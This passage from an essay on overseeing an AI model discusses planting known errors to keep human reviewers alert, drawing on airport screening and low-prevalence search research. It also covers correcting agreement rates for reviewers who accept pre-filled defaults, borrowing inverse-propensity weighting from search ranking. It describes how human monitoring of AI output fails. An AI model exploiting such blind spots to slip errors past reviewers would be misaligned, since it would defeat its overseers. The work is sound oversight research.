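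Such results are of little use if nobody studies them. GAO found that software problems had kept some airports' projection results out of the national database, which limited their use in training. TSA officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends.

### Rare errors and the effect of planting more

Planted errors might also make people better at finding real ones, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but they did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other items. The average increase in the evidence they needed was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report bigger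 increases, so the true figure may be lower. In some experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

Most of these experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of the images. Errors in a good assistant's work may be much rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting extremely rare items. Detection varied with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

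Overseers may also miss more errors as the assistant improves because they may dismiss warning signs they notice. A bookkeeper may open the delivery note, see something odd and still decide that the payment is probably fine, because payments nearly always are.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones. Students looked for a rare letter among similar ones, and the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, students' detection rate on ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in most of the planted trials, without more false alarms. In another, students looked for two letters but all the planted trials contained the same one, and detection of the other letter did not improve. A company that plants only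 swapped-digit errors should therefore not expect its overseers to notice more misread contracts.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) is less encouraging. It tested two ways of using the same amount of work in a simulated screening task. In one, two people checked each image. In the other, one person did, and the time saved was spent on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. When the tumour shapes were fairly realistic, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing sign that people had become better at telling images with a target from images without one. For a bookkeeper, a false alarm means changing a correct answer.

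Airport data might settle the matter, but they are mostly secret. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which screeners did better during a run of frequent threats and stayed better for a while after threats became rare again. According to Chen and Howe, other studies found that this benefit fades within a few dozen images, so spreading planted errors out is probably better than putting them all in one training session.

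Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" when they were told after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on planted trials, especially missed ones. A company can take both into account by telling the bookkeeper right away whether she caught a planted error and giving no feedback on her other answers.

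### Planting errors in live decisions

A missed planted error must not harm anyone. A fictitious gun exists only on the screener's monitor, but if a judge approved a planted false warrant application, police might search a real home, and a wrong dose planted in a patient's record might reach the patient. The risk is easier to control in Christiano's scheme because the bookkeeper's answer doesn't decide the payment, so the company only has to keep the planted figure out of the payment system.

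The company also has to keep planted cases out of the training signal. When the bookkeeper misses one, her answer is a figure the company knows is false. The company should remove the planted cases she caught too, because removing only the misses would make her look more attentive in the record than she is.

Overseers should know that the company plants errors, though not which ones. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets, reasoning that nobody could deceive professional radiologists about this in a clinic. The warning probably changes behaviour, so the measured s describes overseers who expect to be tested. If the company stops planting errors, it can't assume s will stay the same.

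If missing a planted error has serious consequences, overseers may learn to recognize planted errors instead of checking for real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might look for signs of a fake image instead of weapons. A bookkeeper whose job depends on her score could similarly learn to spot invented invoices. Realistic errors reduce this risk, and the blind sample can supply them. When two overseers independently reject a hidden default, the company can show that case to a third overseer with the assistant's real mistake in the box.

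Planted errors also take up time that overseers could spend on real cases. If they made up a quarter of the total, as in some of Becker and colleagues' experiments, overseers would have to review 33 planted errors on top of the 100 monthly consultations. At 20 minutes each, that would take 11 more hours a month.

### A correction from search engines

Search engines learn from clicks, which have a similar bias. People click on the first results more often, partly because they may never look at the lower ones. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting. If people look at the tenth result only 10% of the time, a click on it counts ten times as much as a click on a result that everyone sees.

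To estimate how often people look at each position, the search engine randomly swaps results for a small share of searches. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) explains that a result's relevance doesn't change when it moves, so when it gets fewer clicks in fifth place than in first, the difference must come from the position.

Joachims and colleagues tried this on a search engine for scientific articles. They ran the swaps for seven days and trained a ranking system on three weeks of weighted clicks. The trained system beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking. In simulations, a system trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved with more data, just as collecting more answers does not remove a wrong default.

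Weighting clicks works when the bias only hides them. Accepted defaults instead add agreement that nobody felt, and no weight on the acceptances can remove it. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove the equivalent point for search. People trust the ranking and therefore click on some irrelevant results near the top. The chance of a click is then α × relevance + β, where β comes from misplaced trust. The remedy is to replace each click c, which is 1 or 0, with

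(c − β)/α.

For a pre-filled form, β is δ and α is 1 − δ, which gives the same correction as before. At δ = 0.60, each acceptance counts as 1 and each disagreement as −1.5. The 800 answers then add up to 736 − 96 = 640, or 80% of 800. This corrects the total but doesn't identify which 96 of the 736 acceptances should have been disagreements.

Just as a search engine randomises the position of a result, the company has to randomise whether the overseer sees the default on the pre-filled form. Swapping the default between "yes" and "no" would also reveal δ if people accepted both equally readily, but the savings and organ donation studies suggest that they often don't. Swapping would also mean showing overseers answers that are wrong by the assistant's own estimate.

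Every kind of case needs some chance of being blind. The company must not hide the default only when the assistant is unsure, because the blind cases would then be harder than the others. It may hide the default more often for some kinds of invoice, as long as it records the probability for each kind. Ordinary inverse weighting does work here. If half of the unusual invoices and a tenth of the ordinary ones are blind, each blind answer counts twice for an unusual invoice and ten times for an ordinary one.

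### When the correction fails

A single δ can give the right overall rate and still mislead about every kind of case. Suppose half of the 800 invoices are easy and half are hard, and overseers accept defaults more readily on the hard ones:

| | Easy invoices | Hard invoices | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided agreement | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Surviving judgment s | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Recorded agreement | 93% | 91% | 92% |
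| Agreement after correcting with δ = 0.60 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80% |

The correction makes the assistant look worse than it is on easy invoices and better than it is on hard ones, so a real gap of 20 points appears as five. Variation of this size is realistic, since Schmarje and colleagues measured offsets that differed even more between sets of pictures.

Estimating a separate δ for each kind of invoice would solve the problem if there were enough data. With ten equally common kinds, the 1,000 cases provide only 20 blind answers for each, so the margin of error is again about 0.46.

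Overseers also differ from one another, and each one changes over time. If an overseer who never looks handles most of the foreign invoices, using an average δ will correct those invoices too little. A separate δ for each overseer helps only if their habits are stable, and the Medicare study suggests that attention varies a good deal from one occasion to the next. Fatigue may also change δ, so the company should spread blind cases across the working day and record how many forms each overseer has already completed.

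When δ is uncertain, it is safer to correct too little than too much. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating how often people looked at the lower results did little harm, while underestimating it could make the ranking much worse. For the pre-filled form, this means choosing δ towards the low end of its interval.

The correction becomes very unreliable as δ approaches 1. If δ is 0.95 and unaided agreement is 80%, overseers record agreement 99% of the time. An analyst who estimates δ at 0.94 will calculate an unaided rate of 83%, and one who estimates it at 0.98 will calculate 50%. Even with the exact value, about 25 answers provide only as much information about the unaided rate as one blind answer. At δ = 1 the formula divides by zero. The overseers would have recorded the same answers whatever they thought, so the company has to ask them again with a blank form.
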